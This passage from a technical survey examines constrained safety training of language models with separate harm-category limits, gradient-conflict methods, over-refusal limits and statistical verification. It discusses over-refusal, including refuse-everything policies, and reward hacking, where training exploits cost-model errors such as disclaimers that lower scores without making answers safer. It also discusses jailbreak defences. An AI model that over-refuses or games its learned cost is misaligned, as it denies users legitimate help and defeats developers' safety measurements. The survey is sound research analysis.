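The privacy and violence directions partly oppose each other, with an overlap of −0.8, but weighting them equally still lowers both costs. Doubling the weight on privacy raises the violence cost. At this overlap, both costs fall only if neither weight is more than 1.25 times the other. With an overlap of −0.2, one weight could be up to five times the other.

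When the privacy cost is far above its limit and the violence cost is far below its own, training should accept some increase in the violence cost to reduce the privacy cost. If the violence cost is also at its limit, its multiplier should rise until the update reduces both costs. Such an update exists unless the directions that reduce the two costs are exactly opposite. Even then, it may be possible to meet both limits, because these directions change as the policy changes.

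### Leaving constraints out of an update

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, handle overlap and conflict by using only some of the constraints in each update. Their experiments used simulated robots, not language models. The method compares the gradients of two costs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Two constraints are redundant if the similarity is at least $\kappa$ and conflicting if it is at most $-\sigma$. Each update has four steps:

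1. Shuffle the constraints and put the first one in a candidate set.
2. Go through the others in order. Add a constraint if it is neither redundant nor conflicting with any constraint already in the set.
3. Pick one candidate at random and take its gradient, multiplied by its Lagrange multiplier.
4. Scale this gradient by the share of constraints that made it into the set, and combine it with the gradient of the reward.

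In the two-weight example, the similarity is −0.8. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and both multipliers at 1, the method keeps whichever constraint comes first and halves its gradient. If privacy comes first, the update is (0.5, 0), which improves privacy by 0.5 and worsens violence by 0.4, even though equal weights would have improved both. The order is shuffled, so violence comes first in other updates. Over many updates, the average is (0.05, 0.15), which has the same direction as the equal-weight update but is a quarter as large. Yao and colleagues value this randomness because it helps the policy escape poor solutions where opposing gradients would otherwise trap it.

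The robots earned rewards for following a circular path, with limits on crossing a boundary, going too fast and going too slowly. The two speed limits can conflict, but a moderate speed satisfies both. The table below gives results for a simulated car, averaged over four learning algorithms. Costs are scaled so that every limit is 1, and the table shows the worst of the three.

| Constraints used in each update | Reward | Worst cost |
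|---|---|---|
| All, added together | 22 | 2.9 |
| The most violated one | 5 | 2.7 |
| One at random | 213 | 1.5 |
| Gradient Shaping | 197 | 0.7 |

Gradient Shaping earned nearly as much reward as random selection and was the only method whose average met the limits, but it exceeded them with one of the four algorithms. It also continued to perform well with additional limits that had similar speeds and boundaries. Adding such limits is comparable to splitting a harm category into overlapping parts.

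Applying the method to harm categories would require a separate gradient for each constraint, and 14 gradients take as much memory as 14 separate cost models of the same size. If all 14 categories were unrelated, each would influence only one update in 14. The published algorithm can also pick a constraint whose multiplier is zero, in which case that update doesn't penalize any harm. A developer with many slack constraints would have to exclude them first.

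### Interference in language models

Language models show a similar problem when trained on several objectives. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) tested nine existing ways of combining objectives, including Lagrange multipliers, and one new method. In the main test, small models solved mathematics problems and earned rewards for correct answers, clear steps and brevity. Lu and Jiang counted a result as interference when one objective fell from its peak by more than random variation and by more than 15% of its range while another improved.

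By this measure, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective harmed. Eighteen of those runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. The other used a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, on which only a plain weighted sum caused interference. The same objectives can therefore conflict in one model and improve together in another.

Lu and Jiang trained one Qwen2.5 model on accuracy alone to check whether instability in reinforcement learning had also lowered accuracy. Its final accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 35.9% after training on all three objectives, so most of the loss came from combining the objectives.

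Their theory predicts how one small update affects each objective. Written for harm costs, with the combined score $s = r - \sum_j \lambda_j c_j$ and a policy step of size $\alpha$, it is

$$\Delta J_k \;\approx\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(c_k, s)\big] \;=\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Cov}(c_k, r) - \sum_j \lambda_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(c_k, c_j)\Big]$$

The covariances are again taken over responses to the same prompt. A cost falls if responses with a high combined score tend to have a low value of that cost. Suppose the privacy and violence costs each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.8, the multipliers are 2 and 1, and neither cost is related to the reward. The violence cost then changes by $-(2 \times (-0.8) + 1 \times 1) = +0.6$ per unit step. This is the same deterioration as in the two-weight example, but the calculation needs only scored responses, not separate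 gradients. A developer could use it to look for conflicts between categories with little extra work.

The prediction covers only the next step. On an instruction-following test, helpfulness covaried negatively with the combined score on about 42% of prompts and ended below its starting value, as the theory suggests. But accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from its peak even though it almost never covaried negatively with the combined score.

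Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, tracks a running average of these covariances, adjusted for how training weights each response. When an objective's covariance drops below a target, COVER raises that objective's weight, but it never lowers a weight. On the mathematics problems, COVER reduced the fall in accuracy from 14.9 to 10.1 percentage points and raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%, while the brevity score dropped from 0.959 to 0.859. On a programming test, it reduced the fall in the pass rate from 14.1 to 9.0 points.

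The best mathematics result used a target so high that the covariance never reached it, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until it made up 74% of the total weight. With a target inside the normal range, the fall was 16.5 points, no better than with fixed weights. Much of the gain may come from steadily increasing the weight on accuracy, which a simple schedule could also do.

Another drawback of COVER for harm limits is that it reacts to whether an objective is improving, not to whether it meets a threshold. It would add weight to a category that has stopped improving even if harm in that category is already far below the limit. The study also doesn't show whether harm categories conflict. Its only safety test scored harmlessness with a toxic-language classifier, and the starting model already scored 0.999.

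### Updates that improve everything

Another approach, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), looks for an update that improves every objective at once. It uses the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients as the update. If that average has length zero, no small update improves every objective. Otherwise, the update improves each objective by the same amount, as long as every weight is positive.

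Improving all costs equally can miss a larger improvement in one of them. Suppose the privacy gradient in the two-weight example were ten times as long, at (10, 0), because privacy could still improve a lot. MGDA would choose an update of about (0.03, 0.55), which improves both costs by about 0.31. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides each gradient by its length before applying MGDA. The update becomes (0.1, 0.3), which improves privacy by 1.0 and violence by 0.1, in proportion to the gradients' original lengths. To save memory, GAPO calculates the gradients only for the model's last layer.

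The group trained Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, then used the same models to score the results.

| Training | Helpfulness score | Responses scored as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 79.6% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 83.8% |

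GPT-4o also rated GAPO above Safe RLHF when judging answers to a separate set of prompts. The comparison isn't quite even, because Safe RLHF stops trading helpfulness for lower cost once it meets its limit. The starting model's mean cost was −1.78, already below the limit of 0, although nearly a third of its responses were harmful. Li and colleagues suspect that the multiplier fell quickly as a result, which would be another case of the averaging problem.

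*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to preference training. Its method, RACO, starts from a weighted average of the gradients and adds a limited correction towards the objective that would do worst. In the two-weight example, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give an update of (0.4, 0.2), which worsens violence by 0.2. Adding a correction half as long as that update changes it to about (0.22, 0.33), which improves privacy by 0.22 and violence by 0.02. Chen and colleagues found that corrections could favour the less important objective too much, so they cap each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the user gave it.

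On BeaverTails, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the two objectives, RACO generally gave a better trade-off than two other preference methods. When the user put most of the weight on harmlessness, RACO was slightly less harmless but much more helpful than methods that pursued harmlessness regardless of the effect on helpfulness. In one setting, GPT-5.1, told to put harmlessness first, chose RACO's answers only 43% of the time.

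GAPO and RACO have no thresholds, so either can stop with one cost far above an acceptable level. They also treat harmlessness as one objective. With 14 harm categories, an update that improves every objective may be very small, and requiring one would protect categories whose costs are already well below their limits.

### Whether harm limits can be incompatible

A policy that refuses every request would meet every harm limit, however many there are, if refusals score below the threshold in each category, as they usually would. The GAPO results come close to showing this. The model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts and scored 99.5% on harmlessness, but its helpfulness score was far below the starting model's. That experiment used a single harm score, but the argument should carry over to separate categories because a refusal contains no private information, threats or dangerous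 instructions.

The argument fails if the cost model gives refusals a high score, as in Pandit and colleagues' example of a refusal with alarming words. It can also fail if the threshold is strict. If refusals average −2 on self-harm and the threshold is −3, only responses that score lower than the average refusal can meet it. Annotators in the Peking projects favoured safe advice over a bare refusal, so such thresholds are possible.

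Refusing every request fails to meet all the limits if a missing answer counts as harm in some category. For example, a developer might reasonably assign a positive cost to a bare refusal given to a suicidal user. Refusing everything would then break the self-harm limit, but a reply that offers support and withholds dangerous details could still meet every limit.

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of methods that steer an already trained model by changing its internal activations as it reads a prompt. When a request involved both suicide and a weapon, two of the methods began with crisis advice but then gave dangerous details about the weapon. The paper's own method, CAM-Steer, estimates the risk in each harm category and combines the corresponding corrections. Its response offered support and left out the dangerous details. The requirements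 to offer support and to withhold those details were therefore compatible, but the other two methods met only the first.

Results on seven BeaverTails categories also suggest that losses in one category are often avoidable. One steering method raised Llama 3.1-8B's rate of safe responses to hate-related prompts from 71.5% to 85.0% but lowered it for self-harm from 86.5% to 70.0%. CAM-Steer improved all seven categories by at least 9.5 percentage points. These methods don't retrain the model, so the results show that better behaviour was possible but not that training with separate limits would achieve it.

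### Over-refusal as a competing limit

Limits on over-refusal are designed to rule out refusing everything, and they can also help training. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simulated agent that had to reach a goal under several behavioural constraints. With all of them in force, the agent met the constraints through trivial behaviour and never solved the task. Adding a constraint that required success led it to a policy that met the behavioural constraints and solved the task. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later account of the same experiment, reports five behavioural constraints and a required success rate of 99% of episodes. For a language model, the equivalent trivial behaviour is refusing everything, and an over-refusal limit would serve as the success constraint.

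Limits on harm and over-refusal concern different prompts, so a policy that refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one would meet both. The limits can conflict when a model can't reliably tell the two kinds of request apart. Suppose a model gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold, and both kinds of request have normally distributed scores with the same spread. If the averages are two standard deviations apart, refusing 95% of harmful requests means also refusing 36% of harmless ones. If they are three standard deviations apart, it means refusing 9% of harmless ones. With a 10% limit on over-refusal, only the model with the larger separation could still refuse 95% of harmful requests.

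It is hard to tell from a few trained models whether a set of constraints can all be met. If unsafe responses and refusals of harmless prompts were each limited to 5%, both SafeDPO and Safe RLHF would fail on XSTest, SafeDPO because it refuses too many harmless prompts and Safe RLHF because it gives too many unsafe responses. Yet Mu and colleagues' rule-based rewards kept both error rates near 3%, though with a different model and test.

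Wang and colleagues also found that a gain in one goal need not bring an equal loss in the other. On Llama 3.1-8B, CAM-Steer was safer than a simple steering method (92.7% compared with 87.1%) and scored higher on XSTest's harmless prompts (96% compared with 85%).

Some conflicts would remain even for a perfect model. Suppose students and attackers send the same question, and the developer wants to refuse at most 10% of the students and answer at most 5% of the attackers. If the model refuses with probability $q$, the limits require both $q \le 0.10$ and $q \ge 0.95$, which is impossible. Allowing a different kind of response can remove the conflict. A general explanation without operational details, as in safe-completion training, might count as neither a refusal nor a harmful answer.

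### Multipliers that never stop rising

In the student-and-attacker example, the two limits cannot both be met, so dual ascent keeps increasing the sum of their multipliers. The model exceeds the over-refusal limit by $q - 0.10$ and the harm limit by $0.95 - q$, which add up to 0.85 whatever the model does. With a step size of 0.05, the sum of the multipliers therefore rises by at least 0.0425 per update and is at least 42.5 after 1,000 updates.

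If every policy exceeds at least one limit by at least some fixed amount, then some non-negative weighted sum of the violations stays above zero for every policy, and the same weighted sum of the multipliers grows without bound. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) proves a version of this for reinforcement learning in which each state has its own multiplier, which tends to infinity in states where the constraint cannot be met.

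Large multipliers harm the rest of training. With a multiplier of 20, an error of 0.05 in the cost model changes the combined score by 1 point, which may outweigh real differences in helpfulness. In one simulated test in *Direct Behavior Specification*, the multiplier on an unmet constraint grew until the critic's loss diverged and performance collapsed.

A multiplier can rise even when the limit can be met. In that test, it rose because the agent had gone a long time without meeting the constraint. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), which trained agents to control continuous movements, describes multipliers that grow at the start because the agent hasn't yet learned its task. A more direct check is to ignore the reward for a while and train only to reduce the largest violation. If that violation stays above zero, the limits are probably incompatible for that model.

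A linear program can also check whether the limits can all be met, with less compute, by using responses already sampled from the reference policy. It searches for response probabilities that meet every limit on average. If it finds them, some policy meets the limits as the cost models measure them, at least on those prompts. Failure may only mean that the reference policy never produced a suitable response.

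### Deciding which limit gives way

When limits are incompatible, a developer can cap the multipliers, put a price on exceeding each limit or rank the limits.

If a multiplier is capped at $\Lambda$, the penalty for exceeding the limit is at most $\Lambda$ per point, as with Pandit and colleagues' rectified penalty. If the caps on harm and over-refusal are equal in the example, every refusal rate from 10% to 95% has the same total penalty, so the rate depends on the reward. If the harm cap is twice as high and both caps are large, the model refuses 95% of the time. A small change in the caps can therefore move the refusal rate from one extreme to the other. *Direct Behavior Specification* normalizes the multipliers instead, which kept its training stable, but Girgis and colleagues warned that a limit that cannot be met can still dominate the normalized weights.

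Slack variables make the compromise more gradual. They work like the relaxation that Hounie and colleagues used for individual training examples, with a price of $\gamma_k u_k^2$ for loosening limit $k$ by $u_k$. For category limits, the multiplier update becomes

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\Big(\hat{J}_k - d_k - \frac{\lambda_k}{2\gamma_k}\Big)\Big)$$

The new term reduces the multiplier in proportion to the multiplier's size. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026), which isn't about alignment, compares it to weight decay, a common way of keeping a network's weights small. With $\gamma = 10$ for both limits in the example, the multipliers settle at 8.5 instead of growing forever. Slack also loosens binding limits that the policy could have met, as it does with individual examples.

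Under a priority order, training first reduces the most important violation as far as possible. It then reduces the next one without increasing the first, and maximizes the reward last. A developer might put severe harm first, over-refusal second and minor harm third. Applied strictly, this order would allow any amount of over-refusal to prevent a tiny amount of severe harm, so each level needs a tolerance. Each level may also need its own round of training.

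The methods would lead to very different models in the student-and-attacker example, if the penalties are large enough to outweigh the reward:

| Rule | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Caps, harm twice over-refusal | 95% |
| Slack, equal prices | 52.5% |
| Slack, harm price nine times as high | 86.5% |
| Priority order, harm first | 95% |
| Priority order, over-refusal first | 10% |

Equal penalty weights split the violation evenly only in the units of the two costs, so measuring one cost on a different scale would change the refusal rate. Any method therefore sets some priorities between the constraints, even if nobody chose them deliberately.

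In RACO and the preference-based version of GAPO, the user supplies the weights. This suits a choice between brief and thorough summaries, but harm limits often protect people outside the conversation, and an attacker shouldn't be able to set the weight on violence to zero. A user's general preferences also shouldn't decide how the model responds to that user in a crisis. The organization that releases the model has to set these priorities, within the law and with advice from people who know the harm, such as clinicians for self-harm. Li and colleagues point out that no test is widely used to check whether a model's responses match the weights a user asked for. A developer would therefore have to measure each harm and the over-refusal rate separately after training to see whether the priorities had the intended effect.

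## Whether finer costs leave fewer gaps to exploit

A developer's priorities among harm limits only work if the costs measure harm correctly. Separate limits stop low costs in one category from offsetting high costs in another, but separate cost models don't necessarily contain fewer errors for training to exploit. The evidence on whether they do is indirect and mostly comes from experiments designed to answer other questions.

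### How splitting could help

Under a single limit, a policy that exploits an error in one category's measured cost gains room for more harm in the others. In the earlier example with violence, privacy and self-harm prompts, the overall limit allowed a self-harm cost of up to +24. Suppose adding a long disclaimer to an answer about violence lowers its measured cost without making it safer. If the policy learns to do this and the violence cost falls from −3 to −10, the overall limit allows a self-harm cost of up to +66. With separate limits, the self-harm cost must still stay at or below 0, so the error in the violence score affects only violence.

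In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose the proxy compression hypothesis as a more general explanation of such errors. Under this hypothesis, training must compress many human values into a simple score, so very different responses can receive the same score. Strong optimization then finds the responses that score higher than they should. With a single cost, a response that reveals someone's address and one that threatens them might both score +2, whereas separate costs would distinguish them. But a privacy cost trained on yes-or-no labels has the same target for a leaked nickname as for a leaked medical file, so some compression remains within each category. The hypothesis is qualitative and gives no estimate of how much a 14-way split would help.

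Separate scores also make failures easier to see. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 language models. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the overall score rose by 3.8 points while the privacy score fell by 21.7. Across the models, privacy had little correlation with most other scores but a moderate one (0.38) with safety alignment. A developer who watched only a broad safety score could miss a privacy problem.

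The same project measured the gap between each model's best and worst category scores within a test. The gap averaged 16.8 points in tests of safety alignment and 47.0 points in tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Grok 3 scored above 90 in two harm categories of one safety test and below 70 in three others. Some of the categories are attack methods, so the jailbreak gap probably reflects differences between attacks more than between harms. The project tested released models, so its results can't establish whether training with separate costs would have narrowed the gaps.

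This visibility requires separate tests for each harm category. A developer can run the same tests on a model trained with a single cost, without changing the training.

### How splitting could hurt

If 14 cost models, one per harm category, were trained on the same responses as a single model, each would learn from fewer harmful examples, and those for rare categories would have the fewest. More models also mean more chances for one of them to be faulty. If each had an independent 5% chance of an exploitable flaw, the chance of at least one flaw would be $1 - 0.95^{14}$, or 51%, compared with 5% for a single model. However, each flaw might expose only its own category, while a flaw in a single model could expose all 14.

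| Cost models | Chance that at least one category is exposed | Average number of exposed categories |
|---|---|---|
| One, with a 5% chance of a flaw that affects every category | 5% | 0.7 |
| Fourteen, each with a 5% chance of a flaw | 51% | 0.7 |
| Fourteen, each with a 10% chance of a flaw | 77% | 1.4 |
| Fourteen, each with a 2% chance of a flaw | 25% | 0.3 |

If each cost model has a 5% chance of being flawed, splitting makes it far more likely that at least one is flawed but leaves the average number of exposed categories unchanged. The comparison therefore depends on whether a narrow cost model has more or fewer flaws than a broad one. Scarce data would make flaws more likely, though an easier task would make them less likely. The first row also overstates the exposure from a single cost model, because a broad model can have a narrow flaw, such as underrating only the slang names of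 drugs.

The flaws are unlikely to be independent, because cost models that start from the same pretrained network and are trained on the same responses will tend to give wrong scores to the same unfamiliar text. If their flaws always coincided, the 14 models would have a 5% chance of all failing together, the same as the single model in the first row.

A flaw in one cost model can also remove the penalty for a whole category. Suppose the self-harm cost model greatly underrates one style of harmful answer, and the policy adopts that style on most self-harm prompts. The measured average cost falls below the limit, and the self-harm multiplier drops to zero. Training then stops penalizing other dangerous answers about self-harm, even those the cost model scores correctly. With a single cost covering all categories, violations in other categories might have kept the multiplier above zero, and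 training would still penalize those answers.

### Harms that no category covers

Dividing a list of harms more finely doesn't add the harms the list leaves out. BeaverTails, for example, has 14 harm categories, but none for environmental damage. If a user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of used solvent, a response that recommends dumping it in the nearest river could earn a high reward without raising the cost for any category.

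*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models an AI system whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. When the attributes compete for shared resources, improving the ones in the objective can use up what the others need. The paper derives conditions under which continued optimization of any such incomplete objective makes people's overall utility arbitrarily low.

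Suppose nine units of effort can be divided among three kinds of safety, and the value of each kind is the square root of the effort put into it. An even split gives a total value of $3\sqrt{3} \approx 5.2$. Optimizing for only the first two kinds would put 4.5 units into each and none into the third. The measured score would rise from 3.5 to 4.2, while the true total would fall from 5.2 to 4.2. If the neglected kind of safety could get worse without limit, the total could too.

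Language models don't fit these assumptions perfectly. Refusing a dangerous request improves safety in many categories at once, so different kinds of safety don't always compete. The KL penalty also discourages every change from the reference policy, including changes in harms nobody measures. Still, once training penalizes 14 kinds of harmful answer, an unlisted kind may be one of the few remaining ways to earn more reward from a risky request.

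A single cost might capture slightly more kinds of harm than the category list it came from. The comparisons in the Peking datasets concern overall safety, so annotators could prefer the response that doesn't pollute a river even if no category covers pollution. A developer who splits the cost could keep the overall cost as an additional limit. A harmful answer about self-harm would then go undetected only if both the self-harm cost and the overall cost wrongly scored it as safe.

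### Ensembles and shared errors

Researchers have tested this kind of double-checking with ensembles, in which several models score the same quality. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed. They then combined the five scores $R_i$ in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

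$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - w\,\mathrm{Var}(R_i)$$

Suppose four models give a response a score of 1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6. The mean is 2, so averaging ranks this response above one that all five models score at 1.8. Taking the lowest score gives 1, and the disagreement penalty with $w = 0.5$ lowers the score to 0, so both of these methods rank the other response higher.

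To measure overoptimization cheaply, the group used a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. This model labelled the training data, and in some runs they made a quarter of the labels wrong to simulate disagreement between people. In one test, the policy generated up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and the ensemble picked the best. Rating each response by the lowest score from any ensemble member, or with the disagreement penalty, caused no overoptimization, but using the mean score did when the labels were noisy.

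Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Taking the lowest score and penalizing disagreement each reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the quality of the final policy.

These results don't carry over directly to category costs. In an ensemble that uses the lowest score, a bad response gets a high score only if all five models overrate it. If each model had an independent 5% chance of doing so, all five would overrate it about once in 3.2 million cases. Category costs measure different harms, so the privacy cost gives no protection when the self-harm cost is wrong. To get the benefits of both an ensemble and separate categories, a developer could train five shared networks with 14 outputs each and use the highest of the five costs in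 every category.

That calculation also assumes independence, which is unrealistic. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that all the models in an ensemble can overrate the same responses. The problem is worst for text unlike the reward model's training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues classified a response as unsupported if it contained any word or word fragment that a model of the training data predicted would not occur at that point. Their reward model chose the better response in 75.9% of comparisons with supported responses but only 58.1% of those with unsupported ones, and unsupported responses became more common as training went on.

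Splitting the cost wouldn't prevent this drift. If all 14 cost models were trained on the same Alpaca-7B answers, for example, they would all become less reliable as the policy's answers became less like those. The models for categories with few examples would probably degrade sooner, because their data covers a smaller range of text.

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues made an early attempt to use constraints against overoptimization. According to Dai and colleagues, the method combined several reward models and kept each score from rising past the point where it stopped being a useful guide to quality. Each score had its own threshold, much as each harm category would have its own limit, but these thresholds capped rewards rather than costs. Dai and colleagues object that such thresholds ignore whether a response resembles the reward model's training data, and so keep the policy closer to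 its starting point than necessary.

Harm limits have a similar effect without any special design, because a falling multiplier reduces the pressure to push a cost down to values where the score may be meaningless. This prevents only one form of exploitation, since training still favors a harmful response that earns a high reward and a falsely low cost, whatever the multiplier is.

Meta's judge-based system, described earlier, is a later test of several constraints, and Xu and colleagues credit it with avoiding exploitation of the reward model. But its judges added information that the reward model lacked, so this result doesn't show that dividing a fixed amount of information among several constraints would help.

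### More boundaries and more topics

Experiments on classifiers test more directly whether a finer division makes a harm score more accurate. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) introduces the Safety Polytope, which defines a safe region with several flat boundaries in the space of a language model's internal activations. A text counts as safe only if its activations fall on the right side of every boundary. The training labels marked texts as safe or unsafe but did not include the harm category. Some boundaries specialized anyway, with one responding mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying.

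On the BeaverTails data as a whole, the classifiers had the following accuracies:

| Classifier | Llama 2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One boundary | 81.2% | 80.2% | 79.5% |
| Several boundaries | 82.2% | 82.2% | 80.3% |
| Ordinary neural network of similar size | 83.9% | 83.9% | 83.1% |

Additional boundaries raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. An ordinary network with a single verdict was even more accurate, so something other than a lack of separate boundaries limited accuracy. The paper reports larger gains in some individual categories, but those figures are less reliable. Eight of the 14 accuracies with several boundaries are identical for Llama 2 and Ministral, including their standard deviations, which is unlikely for two different models.

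The boundaries mattered more when Chen and colleagues used them to defend against jailbreaks. Whenever the model's activations left the safe region during a response, their method moved them back inside. More boundaries made the defence stronger, up to about 20 for Llama 2 and 30 for the other two models.

On Ministral, the ordinary network classified 92.9% of the test examples from these attacks correctly, compared with 90.8% for the polytope. But when the researchers used each classifier to steer the model, attacks succeeded about 41% of the time with the ordinary network and 3% with the polytope. Accuracy on stored text is evidently a poor guide to how well a score holds up when a model optimizes against it. The polytope's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because steering with it often made Ministral produce incoherent text under attack, and incoherent answers are rarely harmful.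 The experiment also didn't use reinforcement learning or category labels.

Other evidence suggests that dividing harm into topics may matter less than the amount of data. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) combined 2,949 dangerous requests with a range of jailbreaks to make the Egida dataset. They used DPO to train four Llama and Qwen models on one, two, four or six broad topics, such as cybercrime and hate. All the tests used attack styles and topics that were absent from training, including illegal weapons and health.

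Training on more topics reduced successful attacks in some cases, but not significantly, and the amount of training data had a stronger effect. With all the training data, the share of successful attacks on new topics fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. If safety transfers between topics this easily, a policy may be safer on an unlisted harm than the theory of omitted attributes suggests. The transfer also weakens the case for treating each harm as a separate problem.

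But the four models had already been through safety training at Meta and Alibaba, so the new training may have only reinforced what they had learned there. Some of the transfer could also come from a general tendency to refuse. The larger Llama model refused more than 20% of harmless requests after training on nearly 4,000 examples. Egida also didn't test whether a cost model can score a new kind of harm, which is different from a policy learning to refuse across topics.

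### Verifying each category

A learned cost can be wrong, so a developer has to check each category after training with a judge that was not used in training. Suppose the developer wants to show that fewer than 1% of responses to self-harm prompts are harmful. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no harmful response in $n$ independent samples would be $0.99^n$, which drops below 5% at $n = 299$. Therefore, 299 samples with no harmful response are enough to show a rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

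Repeating the test for 14 categories gives an unsafe model more chances to pass at least one test by luck. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the permitted 5% error by 14. Each category then needs 561 failure-free samples, for a total of 7,854. The developer can be 95% confident that the whole list of passing categories is correct.

The correction is unnecessary if the developer will release the model only when it passes the tests for all 14 categories. A model with a failure rate of 1% or more in any category has less than a 5% chance of passing that category's test, however many other tests there are. The developer therefore needs only 299 samples per category, or 4,186 in total.

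Requiring no failures would reject many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% in every category would pass one 299-sample test 74% of the time but all 14 tests only 1.5% of the time. Allowing up to three failures in 773 samples gives the same 95% confidence for each category. The same model would then pass all 14 tests about 89% of the time, but the tests would need 10,822 samples in total.

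An automatic judge's error rate can exceed the failure rate being tested. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, a perfectly safe model has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 samples without a flag. People would have to review the flagged responses, but reviewers disagree with one another. When five members of the Egida team labelled responses to 1,000 requests, they agreed with one another 75.5% of the time and with Llama Guard 3, their automatic judge, 77.7% of the time. So before testing for a 1% failure rate, a developer has to decide what counts as a failure, such as a response that most reviewers call harmful.

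The result also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks that their designers had specified in advance. Passing tests for 14 kinds of harm reveals little about a fifteenth. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main measure was a pass or failure rate, typically without a confidence interval. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, so most would count a mild insult and bomb-making instructions as one failure each.

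A failure rate within a category also doesn't indicate how often users will encounter the harm. Yu and colleagues estimate this by multiplying the share of prompts that a model doesn't refuse by how common such prompts are in real conversations. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku didn't refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts, and such prompts made up 0.05% of conversations in a public collection. That gives about one unrefused self-harm prompt per 91,000 queries, compared with one per 15,000 for hate and toxicity. These are upper estimates of harm, because a response that isn't a refusal may still be safe.

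### A guarantee for one category or many

*High-confidence RLHF* builds verification into the training method. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* describes, the developer sets aside some prompts before training. Training then uses a stricter limit than the real one, to improve the policy's chance of passing the final test. For that test, the trained policy answers the $m$ held-out prompts, and the method calculates an upper bound on the mean cost:

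$$U = \bar{c} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average cost in the sample, $s$ is its standard deviation, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error, and $t$ is the corresponding value from Student's distribution. If $U$ is above the limit, the method returns no model and reports that it found no solution.

One of the experiments used 4,000 held-out prompts. If the costs had a standard deviation of 10 and $\delta$ were 0.1, the average cost would have to be about 0.2 below the limit to pass. Dividing the prompts evenly among 14 categories would raise this margin to about 0.8 in each, or 1.5 with a Bonferroni correction. A developer could therefore extend the method to category limits by collecting more test prompts or accepting wider margins.

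In 30 trials with a small model and $\delta = 0.1$, the method never returned a model that broke its limit. This puts the failure rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence, just inside the permitted 10%. But every trained model passed its safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one. In a separate comparison with one run per threshold, both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only high-confidence RLHF met −9 and −12.

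The guarantee covers the mean of the learned cost, not the amount of real harm. If training exploits an error in the cost model, the held-out test will repeat that error and pass the language model with high confidence. The cost model in these experiments also learned only from comparisons, without the safety labels that would fix its zero point, so a limit of 0 has no clear meaning.

GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated the method's responses as good as or better than Safe RLHF's in all eight harm categories checked. The published percentages correspond to only 83 prompts, or about ten per category, which is far too few to confirm the result in any single category. The guarantee also holds only if users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, and the paper acknowledges that this mix may change when attackers adapt.

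### What a fair comparison would need

None of these experiments uses an independent judge to compare a language model trained with a single cost to the same model trained with one cost per category. Cat-DPO comes closest, but it changes the margins on preference pairs instead of using separate cost models.

A fair experiment should vary the costs and the limits separately, because either could produce an improvement.

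| | One limit | One limit per category |
|---|---|---|
| One overall cost | Ordinary Safe RLHF | The overall cost, averaged separately over each category's prompts |
| One cost per category | The highest cost in each response, averaged over all prompts | Separate costs and separate limits |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of finer costs, and comparing the columns the effect of finer limits. A further version could use the same computing power for an ensemble of overall cost models, to test whether double-checking one score is more useful than splitting it by harm category.

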